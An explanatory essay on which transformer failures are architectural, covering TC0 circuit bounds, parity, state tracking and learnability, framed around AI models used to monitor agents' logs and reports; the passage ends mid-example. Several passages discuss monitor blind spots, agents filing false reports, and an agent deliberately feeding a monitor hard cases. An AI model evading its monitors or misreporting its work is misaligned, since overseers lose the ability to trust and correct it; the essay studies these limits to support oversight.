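# Which safety-relevant failures of transformer models are architectural, and which can training or scaffolding fix?

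## What would make a model failure architectural?

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer passes text through a fixed number of processing layers and outputs either one more piece of text or a score. Engineers choose the number of layers and how they connect before training, and that design is the model's architecture. Training then adjusts the weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine what each layer computes.

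A model failure is architectural if no setting of the weights would let the model do the task. Training cannot fix such a failure, so the remedy has to be a different design or scaffolding, meaning software around the model that gives it tools, memory or repeated calls. If the architecture allows the task but the learned weights are at fault, different training may fix it. This distinction is important for people who use models to monitor other models, because they have to plan around blind spots that training cannot remove.

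People often use the word "architectural" more loosely than this. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes a guessing game with Google's Gemini 3 Fast. The user asked the model to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses only with "higher", "lower" or "you got it". The model answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, answers that no number fits. Gemini 3 Thinking, which writes out its reasoning first, settled on 42 but answered "lower" when the user guessed 42.

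Mozer and colleagues hold that the transformer's design fundamentally limits this sort of tracking. They discuss a similar mix-up, over whether "bank" meant a river bank or a place with a cash machine. They grant that newer models make this mistake much less often, but still call it "a fundamental limitation of the core architecture". They may be right, but a mistake that newer models mostly avoid is weak evidence of an architectural limit, unless the architecture has changed too. Also, the number 42 was already in the text when the model got it wrong. Settling such cases requires knowing what the architecture makes impossible, so we have to start with its parts.

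### The parts of a transformer

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The input layer turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) sets out the standard design, in which every later layer takes in and puts out one vector per position.

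Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. The layer multiplies each position's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every position j and divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key, which gives a score s_ij. Softmax turns these scores into positive shares that sum to one, where position j's share is exp(s_ij) divided by the sum of exp(s_ik) over all positions k. Position i then receives the average of the values, weighted by these shares. If one key matches the query far better than the rest, the result is close to a copy of that key's value, and if all keys match equally well, it is a plain average. In models that generate text, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. Finally, a small feed-forward network transforms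 the vector at each position separately.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into its output, which is the next token or, in a classifier, a number between 0 and 1. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and the weights do not change during it.

A transformer's size is described by its depth (the number of layers), its width (the length d of its vectors) and its precision (the number of bits used to store each number). The length of the input, n, is separate from these. The same weights process ten tokens or a hundred thousand. "Fixed depth" means that a longer input adds more vectors, all processed in parallel, but no more layers.

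Fixed depth can limit a transformer's ability to perform computations with a large serial depth, meaning a long chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Mozer and colleagues argue that each new state depends on the previous state and the latest input, so it has to sit in a higher layer than the previous state did, and eventually the layers run out. This applies when updates are done one at a time. Some chains of updates can be reduced to a single formula that one layer can compute directly, so a long chain does not by itself prove that a transformer can't do the task.

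Theoretical results about transformers depend on the numerical precision they assume. A position that spreads its attention evenly over n tokens gives each a share of 1/n, and with a fixed number of bits, that share eventually rounds to zero as n grows. Theorists therefore commonly let the precision grow in proportion to log n, which increases slowly (the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20).

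### What no weights can compute, and what training does not find

A model has an expressivity limit on a task if no setting of its weights can compute the task. It has a learnability limit if some setting can, but training does not find one, or finds one that works only for short inputs. Parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, gives an example of each.

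Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that no transformer with a single layer computes parity on inputs of every length. Flipping any one bit of a string changes its parity, so a string of n bits always has n single flips that change the answer. In a one-layer transformer, attention can only form ratios of weighted sums of the input bits, and a fixed formula over those sums decides the output. Averaged over all strings, the output of such a function changes for at most about √n of the n possible flips, up to factors of log n, which is too few for parity once the strings are long enough. More training data would not remove this limit, and neither would wider vectors or finer precision, so long as they stay the same size while the strings grow. One layer can still compute majority (whether more than half the bits are 1), because evenly spread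 attention yields the average of the bits and the output only has to compare it with one half.

The expressivity limit on parity disappears with two layers. Kozachinskiy and colleagues also built a four-layer transformer for the task that uses ordinary softmax attention and works left to right, as text generators do. Suitable weights therefore exist, but training may not find them. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained four-layer transformers on 65,536 examples of eight-bit strings. Only 256 such strings exist, so a short lookup table would have solved the task. Across five runs, accuracy on the training examples themselves ranged from 49.7% to 59.1%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

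Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the main barrier here is optimisation, the search for good weights, rather than expressivity. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) supports this conclusion with a theorem. On long inputs, a transformer with random starting weights almost surely has a significant number of strings on which flipping any single bit leaves its output unchanged. Parity has no such strings, and the paper uses this difference to prove that training cannot learn parity once the inputs are long enough.

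Some learnability limits are easier to overcome. Altabaa and colleagues also found that small transformers failed to learn whether a given link appears in a list of links, one of the simplest questions about a network diagram. The models learned the task when training gave feedback on every link instead of only on the final answer. With only the first result, a reader might well have called the failure architectural.

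### A ladder of problem classes

To prove results about every transformer of fixed depth, rather than about one layer and one task, theorists compare transformers with circuits. A circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each of which computes something simple from the inputs or from earlier gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. Like shallow circuits, transformers do a lot of computation in parallel and little in sequence.

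A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem about texts of any length needs a family of circuits, one for each length. If the answer depends only on the input's length, an unrestricted family can have the right answer built into each circuit. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) shows that tiny circuits of this kind can give the right answers even to some problems that no computer program can solve. The usual fix is to require uniformity, which means that one simple program must generate every circuit in the family.

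Six classes of problems recur in this literature. In the three circuit classes, the number of gates must be polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

AC0 contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs. An example is checking whether any entry in a list carries a warning flag, which takes a single OR gate. TC0 adds majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1, so it also includes checking whether most entries carry the flag. NC1 allows only AND, OR and NOT gates with at most two inputs, but circuit depth can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) gives the evaluation of Boolean formulas as an example. The task is to determine whether a statement such as "the key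 had expired, or the session was closed and nobody had reopened it" is true, given the truth of each part. The statement can be nested to any depth.

The other three classes describe ordinary step-by-step programs. L contains the problems a program can solve when its working memory grows only with log n, which is room for a fixed number of bookmarks in the input and little else. Whether a network of two-way roads connects one town to another is such a problem. NL allows the same memory but lets the program guess, and the answer counts as yes if some run of guesses succeeds. That handles one-way roads: guess the next junction, and remember only where you are and how many steps you have taken. P contains everything a program can solve in polynomial time. An example is whether a conclusion follows from a list of facts and if-then rules, which one can settle by going through the rules until nothing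 new comes out. Each class contains the one before it:

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P

The first step is strict, since the majority function provably lies outside AC0, but nobody has proved that any other step is. Most theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, yet Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that even TC0 = P has not been ruled out. In November 2026, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, but the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that it did not provide a way to separate these classes.

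In a single pass, a fixed-depth transformer whose precision grows like log n, where n is the input length, can solve only problems in TC0, which is near the bottom of the hierarchy of complexity classes. If its precision is a fixed number of bits, it can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class. If TC0 and NC1 differ, then neither kind of transformer can solve the hardest problems in NC1 in one pass. A theorem that depends on an assumption like this is called a conditional result.

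### Two jobs for an overseer

A software agent working overnight on a company's servers might leave a log of thousands of actions, such as creating accounts, copying files, renaming folders, and granting and withdrawing permissions. If an overseer then wants to know who can read the customer database, no single line of the log is enough, because a permission granted on line 40 may have been withdrawn on line 900 and restored on line 2,000 when the user was added to a group. The overseer has to start with the permissions that were in place before the agent began and apply the changes in order. This is called state tracking, which means working out the current state of something from its starting state and the changes made to it.

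The agent has also written a report, in which it states that all tests passed before the release, no customer data left the server and the work stayed within budget. The overseer has the test results, the network records and the invoices, and must decide whether all these statements can be true together, which is called consistency checking. Comparing statements two at a time will catch some false reports and miss others. Suppose that, according to the records, the backup finished before the migration began, the migration finished before the tests began, and the tests finished before the backup began. Any two of these statements are consistent, so comparing pairs would not reveal that all three can't be true.

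In its simplest form, state tracking means following a few objects through a long series of rearrangements. With five objects, this is already as hard as any problem in NC1, a classical result that Altabaa and colleagues cite. Tracking state in real logs is usually easier, because most entries are irrelevant to the question and many changes overwrite earlier ones.

An AI system can do either job as a single-pass monitor or a reasoning monitor. A single-pass monitor judges a text in one forward pass. It may be a classifier that labels transcripts as safe or unsafe, a reward model that scores answers during training, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads another model's internal vectors. A reasoning monitor writes a chain of thought before it gives its verdict, using what it has already written as input as it continues.

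A single-pass monitor is cheap enough to run on everything an agent does, but it has the same number of layers whether the log is ten lines long or ten thousand. A reasoning monitor runs through all its layers again for each token it writes, so its serial depth grows with the length of its reasoning. This can let a transformer solve problems outside TC0, and any problem in P if the reasoning can be long enough. However, generating that reasoning takes extra time and money for every transcript.

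### Four tests for the word "architectural"

Showing that a failure is architectural requires a theorem that covers all possible weights, because a failed experiment shows only that certain training runs ended at weights that do not work. Even when a theorem predicts a failure, the failure may have another cause. Several of the theories that Altabaa and colleagues compared correctly predicted that parity would be hard for transformers, but they attributed the difficulty to expressivity, when the problem in the experiments was training. If the theorem holds only under some condition, then so does the claim that the failure is architectural.

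The theorem's assumptions also matter, because changing them can reverse the result. Parity is again an example. Kozachinskiy and colleagues recount a 2020 proof that fixed-depth transformers cannot compute parity if each attention step picks out exactly one position, a simplification called hard attention. Two years later, other researchers computed it in two layers with softmax attention, but they needed position vectors that depend on the total length of the input, which is itself an unusual assumption. Precision and width matter too, as does whether they can grow with the input.

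Most of these theorems concern a single model that has to handle inputs of every length, and they don't establish how long an input must be before that model fails. For any one length, a large enough model can memorise the answers. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) proves that some tasks need more layers than others. Its experiments left out position information because, with it included, the negative results were expected to require extremely long inputs. A limit that appears only on long inputs can still do harm. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) describes transformers that perform almost perfectly up to a critical length and then fail abruptly. If a monitor behaved like that, tests on short logs would not reveal the failure on long ones.

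Finally, a theorem applies to a deployed system only if the system matches the theorem's model. The theorems above concern a single forward pass. Altabaa and colleagues gave five commercial language models 17 small tasks with reasoning switched off, and the models reliably solved only two, both of which amount to finding a single item in a list. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to the largest size tested, 128 items. Even a failure without reasoning may not be architectural. The commercial models failed at majority on longer inputs, but fixed depth can't be the cause, because small transformers trained only on that task learned it and could still do it at eight times their training length. A product may also combine several systems. If a single-pass classifier monitors an agent that reasons at length, a theorem about single passes applies to the classifier but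 not to the agent.

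## What can a transformer not compute in a single pass?

The main theorem about single passes sets an upper bound on what a transformer can compute, whatever its weights. It applies to transformers with a fixed number of layers, width at most polynomial in the input length n, and at most c·log n bits per number, for some constant c. Every function that such a transformer computes in one pass is in TC0, the class of functions computable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with majority gates (also called threshold circuits).

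Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved the fixed-width version in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. Their definition of a transformer lets an attention weight be any function of the vectors at two positions, and the feed-forward step be any function of the vector at one position. Each function's input, output and working memory must fit in O(log n) bits (at most a constant times log n). Real transformers with this precision are a special case, so the limit applies to them too.

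### Turning a layer into a circuit

The proof replaces each part of a forward pass with a small circuit, usually a lookup table. For a text of n tokens, a function that reads c·log n bits has only n^c possible inputs, so a polynomial-size circuit can list them all. Each possible input has an AND gate that detects it, and each output bit has an OR gate that combines the AND gates for the inputs where that bit is 1. Including the NOT gates, the circuit has depth three, however complicated the function is. For 1,024 tokens and a function that reads 20 bits, the table has about a million rows.

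The circuit for a whole transformer works as follows:

1. A table turns each token and its position into a vector.
2. For every pair of positions i and j, a table gives exp(s_ij), the attention weight before normalisation. All n² tables work in parallel.
3. For each position i, the circuit adds up the n weights.
4. Tables divide each weight by that sum and multiply the result by the value at position j.
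5. The circuit adds up these n products, which gives the attention average.
6. A table applies the feed-forward network.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat for every layer. AND and OR gates alone cannot add n numbers in constant depth, so steps 3 and 5 need majority gates. With some constant inputs added, a majority gate can test whether at least k of n bits are 1. Running this test in parallel for every k from 1 to n gives the number of 1s in a column of binary digits, and a fixed number of further steps combines the column counts into a total.

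If the adding circuit has depth a, one layer has depth 3 + a + 3 + a + 3, or 9 + 2a. A transformer with D layers then has depth 3 + (9 + 2a)D. This depth doesn't depend on the length of the text, though a longer text requires more gates. Transformers are practical to train at large scale because they process all positions at once. Merrill and Sabharwal see the fixed depth as the tradeoff for this parallelism, and speculate that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits.

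Lookup tables work only while the numbers are short, since a table for 1,000 bits would need 2^1000 rows. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, avoided the tables by carrying out the arithmetic itself in constant depth. Threshold circuits can add n numbers, multiply n numbers together and divide one number by another, even if each number has polynomially many bits. (Multiplying n numbers was the hard case, which other researchers settled in 2002.)

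The remaining operation is the exponential in softmax. The circuit writes x as k·ln 2 + r, where k is a whole number and r lies between 0 and ln 2, so that exp(x) = 2^k · exp(r). Multiplying by 2^k is easy in binary, and exp(r) is the sum of the series 1 + r + r²/2 + r³/6 + …. Because r is less than 0.7, the later terms shrink quickly, and the circuit needs a number of terms proportional to p to get p correct bits. It computes all the terms at once and then adds them.

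### Why the parity proof needs hard attention

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves that fixed-depth transformers with hard attention cannot compute parity. An overseer has to compute parity to work out a switch's final setting from a log of commands that toggle it, because the switch differs from its initial setting exactly when the number of toggles is odd.

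Hahn's proof fixes a few input bits so that they capture the model's attention. For any hard-attention transformer, an adversary can fix 10% of the bits so that the output depends on at most c of the remaining free bits, where c does not grow with the input length. The adversary does this layer by layer, each time choosing bits that draw high scores from many heads at once. If the string is long enough, some free bit has no effect on the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity, so the transformer gives a wrong answer on one of the two strings.

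The same method shows that hard attention cannot check whether nested brackets match. The method does not apply to checking whether a string contains a 0, because a single 0 determines the answer and one attention head can detect it.

The argument fails for softmax attention because softmax gives every position a positive share, so no choice of fixed bits can make a head ignore the others completely. Hahn proved a weaker result for softmax: if the functions inside the layers are smooth, changing one token of an input of length n changes the output by at most a constant times 1/n. This limits the model's confidence but not its accuracy. A classifier could give every odd string a 0.5001 probability of being odd and every even string 0.4999, and it would always be right.

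In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a two-layer softmax transformer that computes parity, which is whether a string has an even or odd number of 1s, using vectors of nine numbers. In the first layer, uniform attention gives every position the fraction k/n, where k is the number of 1s and n is the input length. Each position i also has i/n in its position vector, so the feed-forward network can test whether i equals k and flag only position k. In the second layer, one head gives extra weight to even positions and another to odd ones. The difference between their outputs shows whether the flagged position, and therefore k, is even or odd.

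The construction classified strings of up to 1,000 bits perfectly, but with almost no confidence. When n is even, the final score is plus or minus 2·tanh(c)/n², where c is a constant chosen by the designer. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, the probability differs from one half by about four parts in ten million. Layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales each vector to a fixed size, can magnify this gap arbitrarily. But implementations add a small constant to the rescaling formula for numerical stability, so confidence still falls as strings get longer.

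Dilution also affects simpler tasks. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers to report whether a string begins with a 1, which requires attention to only one position. If that position's score is 5 points above all the others in a string of n tokens, its share of the attention is exp(5)/(exp(5) + n − 1), which is about 60% for 100 tokens but 1.5% for 10,000. The trained models had trouble with strings longer than those in their training data. Multiplying the attention scores by log n solved the problem, so it was not an expressivity limit. A classifier that has to find one incriminating line in a long log could have the same problem.

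Theories of what transformers can compute make wrong predictions if they leave out attention's ability either to average over positions or to pick out one position by its content. For example, hard attention, which leaves out averaging, cannot compute majority on long inputs, but small trained transformers learn this task. Altabaa and colleagues proved that for a retrieval task of size m, a transformer whose attention can only take plain averages needs a width that grows exponentially with m, while a single softmax head needs a width proportional to m.

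### How much the precision matters

The upper bound depends on the type of attention and on how the model stores numbers:

| Attention | Numbers | Upper bound | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position only | Any rational numbers | AC0 | Kolaitis and Sengupta |
| Softmax | Fixed number of bits | AC0 | Kolaitis and Sengupta |
| Softmax | O(log n) bits | TC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Even split among the top-scoring positions | Exact rational numbers, no layer normalisation | TC0 | Chiang |
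| Softmax | Polynomially many bits | TC0 | Chiang |
| Softmax | Exact real numbers, with a minimum margin | TC0 | Chiang |

The margin in the last row is the distance between the model's score and the threshold for a yes or no. It must be at least 2^(−q(n)) for some polynomial q, which is far too small for any real computer to register, and Chiang acknowledges that such precision is impractical. The result is still useful because it shows that more precise arithmetic would not remove the limit.

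The circuits must also be uniform for the bound to allow comparisons with classes such as L and P. The first TC0 bound, for attention split evenly among the top-scoring positions, did not establish uniformity. *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (Strobl, 2023) later proved it. For softmax attention, Merrill and Sabharwal generated the circuits with a program that uses logarithmic memory. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) strengthened this result by showing that a program can answer any question about the circuit's wiring in O(log n) time.

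When a model stores numbers in a fixed number of bits, sums eventually stop growing. In a common 16-bit format, a count that goes up by one gets stuck at 2,048, because 2,049 rounds back down. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under this limit, the original 2017 transformer design without position information can recognise only properties that depend on how often each token occurs, counted up to some cap. "Exactly five a's" is such a property, but "more a's than b's" is not. Models in use have position information, so this result does not describe them directly.

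The TC0 bound is the safer guide to what a 32-bit model cannot compute at practical input lengths, even though real models use a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32. With fixed precision, the AC0 bound applies on long enough inputs. But log n grows so slowly that, at practical lengths, a 32-bit model has about as much precision as is assumed for the TC0 bound. Applying the AC0 bound at those lengths would wrongly rule out computing majority.

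### Why a wider model does not escape

Companies can make a model more powerful by widening its layers instead of adding more of them. In the circuit proof, widening a layer adds gates side by side, so if the width is polynomial in n, the number of gates stays polynomial and the depth stays constant. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) uses this argument to extend the TC0 bound to every fixed-depth transformer of polynomial width, provided that a program with logarithmic memory can generate the weights for each n. Under that condition, a fixed-depth transformer could solve a problem outside TC0 only if its width grew faster than any fixed power of n.

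The theorem also covers padding tokens, meaningless extra tokens that give the model more positions to compute with. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) proved that a majority vote over polynomially many chains of thought also stays in TC0 if each chain has a constant length. Unless TC0 contains all of L, such a vote does barely better than guessing on large instances of a graph-connectivity task. The same reasoning applies to a vote among single-pass monitors, since counting their votes adds only one majority gate to the circuit.

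Merrill and Sabharwal also measured how much width helps in practice. They trained six-layer transformers with widths from 128 to 1,024 to track five objects through a sequence of rearrangements. For each width, they recorded the furthest position at which the best model was at least 95% accurate. The results fit n = 7.2·log2(w) − 41.7, where n is that position and w is the width, so each doubling of the width added about seven tokens. If this held indefinitely, 1,000 tokens would require a width of more than 10^43. That is a long way to extrapolate from four widths, and better training might have found better weights. Still, the pattern agrees with the theorem, and adding layers helped far more than adding width.

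Width does help with problems inside TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that fixed-depth transformers with polynomial width and O(log n) precision can compute everything in TC0, so the bound is exact in that setting. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) show that width can substitute for depth on one task, a chain of L lookups in which each result determines where to look next. They prove, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that a text-generating transformer with L layers needs a width that grows as a power of n, while one with L + 1 layers needs only a power of log n.

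### Problems out of reach

To show that a problem lies beyond these transformers, theorists usually show that it is complete for some larger class, meaning that every problem in the class reduces to it by a simple translation. If a fixed-depth transformer could solve the complete problem on inputs of every length, the whole class would collapse into TC0. Each result below is therefore conditional on TC0 being smaller than the class named:

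- **NC1:** composing a long series of permutations of five objects, and evaluating a nested Boolean formula.
- **L and NL:** deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, with two-way links for L and one-way links for NL. An overseer faces this problem when asking whether an account can reach a database through a chain of permissions.
- **P:** evaluating a circuit of any depth, deciding whether a set of facts and if-then rules is consistent, solving a system of linear equations, and deciding whether a given grammar can produce a given string.
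- **NP:** deciding whether a set of arbitrary logical statements can all be true together. NP contains the problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time.

The assumptions further down the list are safer. If TC0 differs from NC1, it must also differ from every larger class, but it could equal NC1 and still differ from P.

Small changes to a problem can determine whether a transformer can solve it in a single pass. A softmax transformer can check that the brackets in a Boolean formula match, but Chiang points out that it cannot determine whether the formula is true unless TC0 equals NC1. Similarly, for any fixed circuit depth, Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that reads a description of a threshold circuit and its input and computes the result. Transformers are unable to evaluate only those circuits whose depth can grow without limit.

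The theorem is much less useful for predicting what a model will do well. The TC0 bound rules out only two of the 19 tasks that Altabaa and colleagues compared: finding paths in networks with one-way links and in networks with two-way links. Neither the small models nor the commercial models without reasoning mastered either task. But the small models learned only 8 of the 17 tasks that the bound allows. They even failed to learn to tell whether a single link exists, so their failure to find paths is weak evidence for the theorem. The commercial models are better evidence because they could check for single links but not find paths.

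In their August 2026 survey, Kolaitis and Sengupta find that essentially all known results on transformers without chain of thought place them inside TC0. They say the central challenge now is to relate such theorems to how trained models behave.

### What the theorem leaves open for inputs of limited length

The theorem does not give the length at which a particular model first fails. Calculating that length would require a proof that circuits of a given size cannot handle inputs of a given length. Proofs strong enough to do this for the problems listed above would also settle the open conjectures.

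Even when a theorem includes explicit numbers, they can be far from practical. The lower bound of Chen and colleagues applies when the number of heads, times the width of each head, times the precision in bits, is at most n^(2^(−4L)), where n is the length of the text in tokens and L is the number of layers. For two layers, the exponent is 1/256. If the product is 1,000, which is small for a real model, the theorem applies only to texts of at least 10^768 tokens.

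Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough to decide connectivity in any network of up to 128 points, and that 80 layers are enough for up to about 2.1 billion. But their construction uses n³ padding tokens for a network of n points, which is about 2 million tokens for the smaller network and roughly 10^28 for the larger one. It also shows only that suitable weights exist. So if a 32-layer monitor fails on a network of 50 points, it has not reached a proven limit of its architecture, but more training might not fix it.

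The theorem also concerns only exact solutions, meaning correct answers on every input. A monitor could be right about 99% of long logs without contradicting the theorem, because the hard cases may be rare in ordinary use. That accuracy is less reassuring if the monitored agent decides what goes into the log, since the agent could produce hard cases on purpose.

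## How firmly are these limits proved?

Researchers agree that a fixed-depth transformer computes only functions in TC0 in a single pass, but they have not proved that problems such as tracking five objects lie outside TC0. Some other published limits assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI systems refuted in October 2026. A few limits require no unproved assumption, but they apply only to very shallow models or to impossibly long texts.

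### Limits that assume TC0 is smaller than NC1

Separating TC0 from NC1 requires proving that constant-depth threshold circuits for some NC1 problem need more than polynomially many wires (connections between gates). Known lower bounds are far weaker than that. According to *TC0 wires*, a page in an online catalogue of open problems, the record as of August 2026 dated from 1997, when Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved that a threshold circuit of depth d needs at least n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires to compute the parity of n bits, where c is about 2.41. The exponent is 1.17 at depth 2 and 1.00015 at depth 10. For a million bits, the depth-10 bound is about 1,002,000 wires, ignoring constant factors. The circuit for a 32-layer transformer has a depth of more than 290 and far more than n² gates, so a bound like this does not constrain it.

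The record is closer to a separation than it appears from these numbers, because small circuits for short inputs can be combined into nearly linear-sized circuits for long ones. Suppose a threshold circuit of some fixed depth could compose m permutations of five objects using m³ wires. To compose n permutations, we can cut the list into blocks of n^(1/20). The n^(19/20) blocks each need n^(3/20) wires, for a total of n^1.1. Each block yields one permutation, so the list is now shorter, and 20 such rounds reduce it to a single permutation. The combined circuit is 20 times as deep, which is still constant, and has at most 20·n^1.1 wires. Smaller blocks bring the exponent arbitrarily close to 1.

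So nobody has to prove a superpolynomial bound directly. If this task needed n^1.2 wires at every constant depth, no polynomial-size circuit of constant depth could do it. Allender and Koucký proved in 2010 that a bound of n^(1+ε) for evaluating Boolean formulas, with any fixed ε above zero, would separate TC0 from NC1 if it held at every constant depth. In 2019, Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed that the 1997 form of the bound would be enough if it held for an NC1-complete problem and for every c above 1, not only for 2.41.

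One reason for the lack of progress is the natural-proofs barrier. Many lower-bound proofs find a property that most functions have but no function with small circuits has, and that is easy to check from a function's table of values. Such a property would distinguish random functions from pseudorandom ones, which cryptographers design to look random. Some candidate pseudorandom functions are in TC0, and if they are secure, no proof of this kind can show that a problem needs superpolynomial threshold circuits.

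The barrier does not rule out other kinds of proof. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, suggests that the November 2026 proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, avoid the barrier by using diagonalisation. This old technique constructs a function that differs from every small circuit on at least one input. None of the complexity results that AI systems produced in October and November 2026 appears to separate TC0 from NC1, but a separation could come soon.

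The circuits for transformers are uniform, so everything a fixed-depth transformer computes in one pass is in P. A proof of P ≠ NP would therefore show that no such transformer can decide in one pass whether an arbitrary set of logical statements is consistent. It would not rule out TC0 = NC1, so the limit on state tracking would remain conditional.

Some limits of this kind are already unconditional, but they concern much harder problems, which few overseers need to solve. The space hierarchy theorem implies that L is smaller than PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. Uniform TC0 lies inside L, so no fixed-depth transformer can solve every instance of a PSPACE-complete problem in one pass. One such problem is deciding which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on boards of any size.

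If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, some fixed-depth transformer of polynomial width could track five objects over any number of steps. But it might need thousands of layers and a width of n^50, and training might never find the weights. The claim that no such transformer exists would be false, but that alone would not make the monitors in use able to follow long logs. Something similar has now happened to another conjecture.

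### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". With n variables, there are 2^n assignments to try. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), proposed in 1999, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time for some constant c above zero. Under the stronger Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), the best possible running time approaches that of trying all 2^n assignments as the clauses are allowed to get longer.

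OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its model had refuted ETH, and therefore also SETH, since SETH implies ETH. Anthropic published its own refutation the next day, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both companies supplied proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that within about a month Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had written an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained.

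Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). For clauses of any fixed length, n variables and m clauses, it is

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every constant c, which refutes ETH. But the fraction shrinks very slowly, and with logarithms to base 2 it is still about 0.97 for a million variables.

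The technique depends on the order of calculation. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) describes Anthropic's version as rewriting a count as a sum of positive and negative terms, then choosing an efficient order of evaluation for each term and repeating the process. For example, multiplying a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ by c₁d₁ + … + cₙdₙ takes 2n + 1 multiplications if one computes the two sums first, whereas expanding the product first would create n² terms.

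The new algorithm is no faster at any practical size. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider uses the parameters from the paper that presents the algorithm to calculate when it stops being an exhaustive search. The version that achieves the stated running time does so only at 2^131071 variables and clauses, and the simpler version in the main text needs 2^(10^10) variables. No computer could store an input of either size. A lower bound that assumed ETH has still lost its proof.

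The refutation of ETH does not affect the separations between TC0, NC1, L and P, because the new running time is still far from polynomial. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, and raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Bill Gasarch published two-year-old notes saying that he found P ≠ NP convincing partly because an efficient algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give efficient algorithms for all of NP. He regretted that ETH and two other popular hypotheses had no comparable support, and all three were refuted within a month. TC0 ≠ NC1 has better support by this standard, since a constant-depth circuit for one NC1-complete problem would put all of NC1 in TC0. But NC1 is a much smaller class than NP, so its collapse into TC0 would be less surprising.

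### Finding the two most similar documents

The loss of SETH matters for an argument about replacements for attention. Attention compares every pair of tokens, so its running time grows with the square of the text's length. Mamba and other alternatives run in nearly linear time. In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, Alman and Yu (2024) argued that every faster-than-quadratic model must fail at some tasks that a transformer can do.

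Alman and Yu's tasks start with N documents, each represented by a list of 0s and 1s that records which of ℓ keywords it contains. The model must find the most similar or least similar pair, where similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. An overseer might look for the most similar pair to spot agents that copy each other's reports. Alman and Yu proved that, if SETH is true, then for every ε above zero there is a constant c such that no algorithm finds the least similar pair in O(N^(2−ε)) time when ℓ = c·log N. The same bound holds for finding an approximately least similar pair, and for finding the most similar pair when one document must come from each of two collections. For the most similar pair within a single collection, their proof needs more keywords.

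The proof uses the orthogonal vectors problem, which asks whether a collection of lists of 0s and 1s contains two with no 1 in the same place. If each list records which keywords a document contains, two such lists represent documents that share no keywords, so their similarity is zero, the lowest possible. Finding the least similar pair of documents therefore solves the orthogonal vectors problem.

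SETH comes in because a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would give a fast one for satisfiability. Split the formula's n variables into two halves. For each assignment to one half, write a vector with one entry per clause: 0 if the assignment already satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't. Two vectors from different halves have no 1 in common exactly when the two assignments together satisfy every clause. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) gives a small example:

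(x₁ or y₁) and (not x₁ or y₂) and (x₂ or not y₁)

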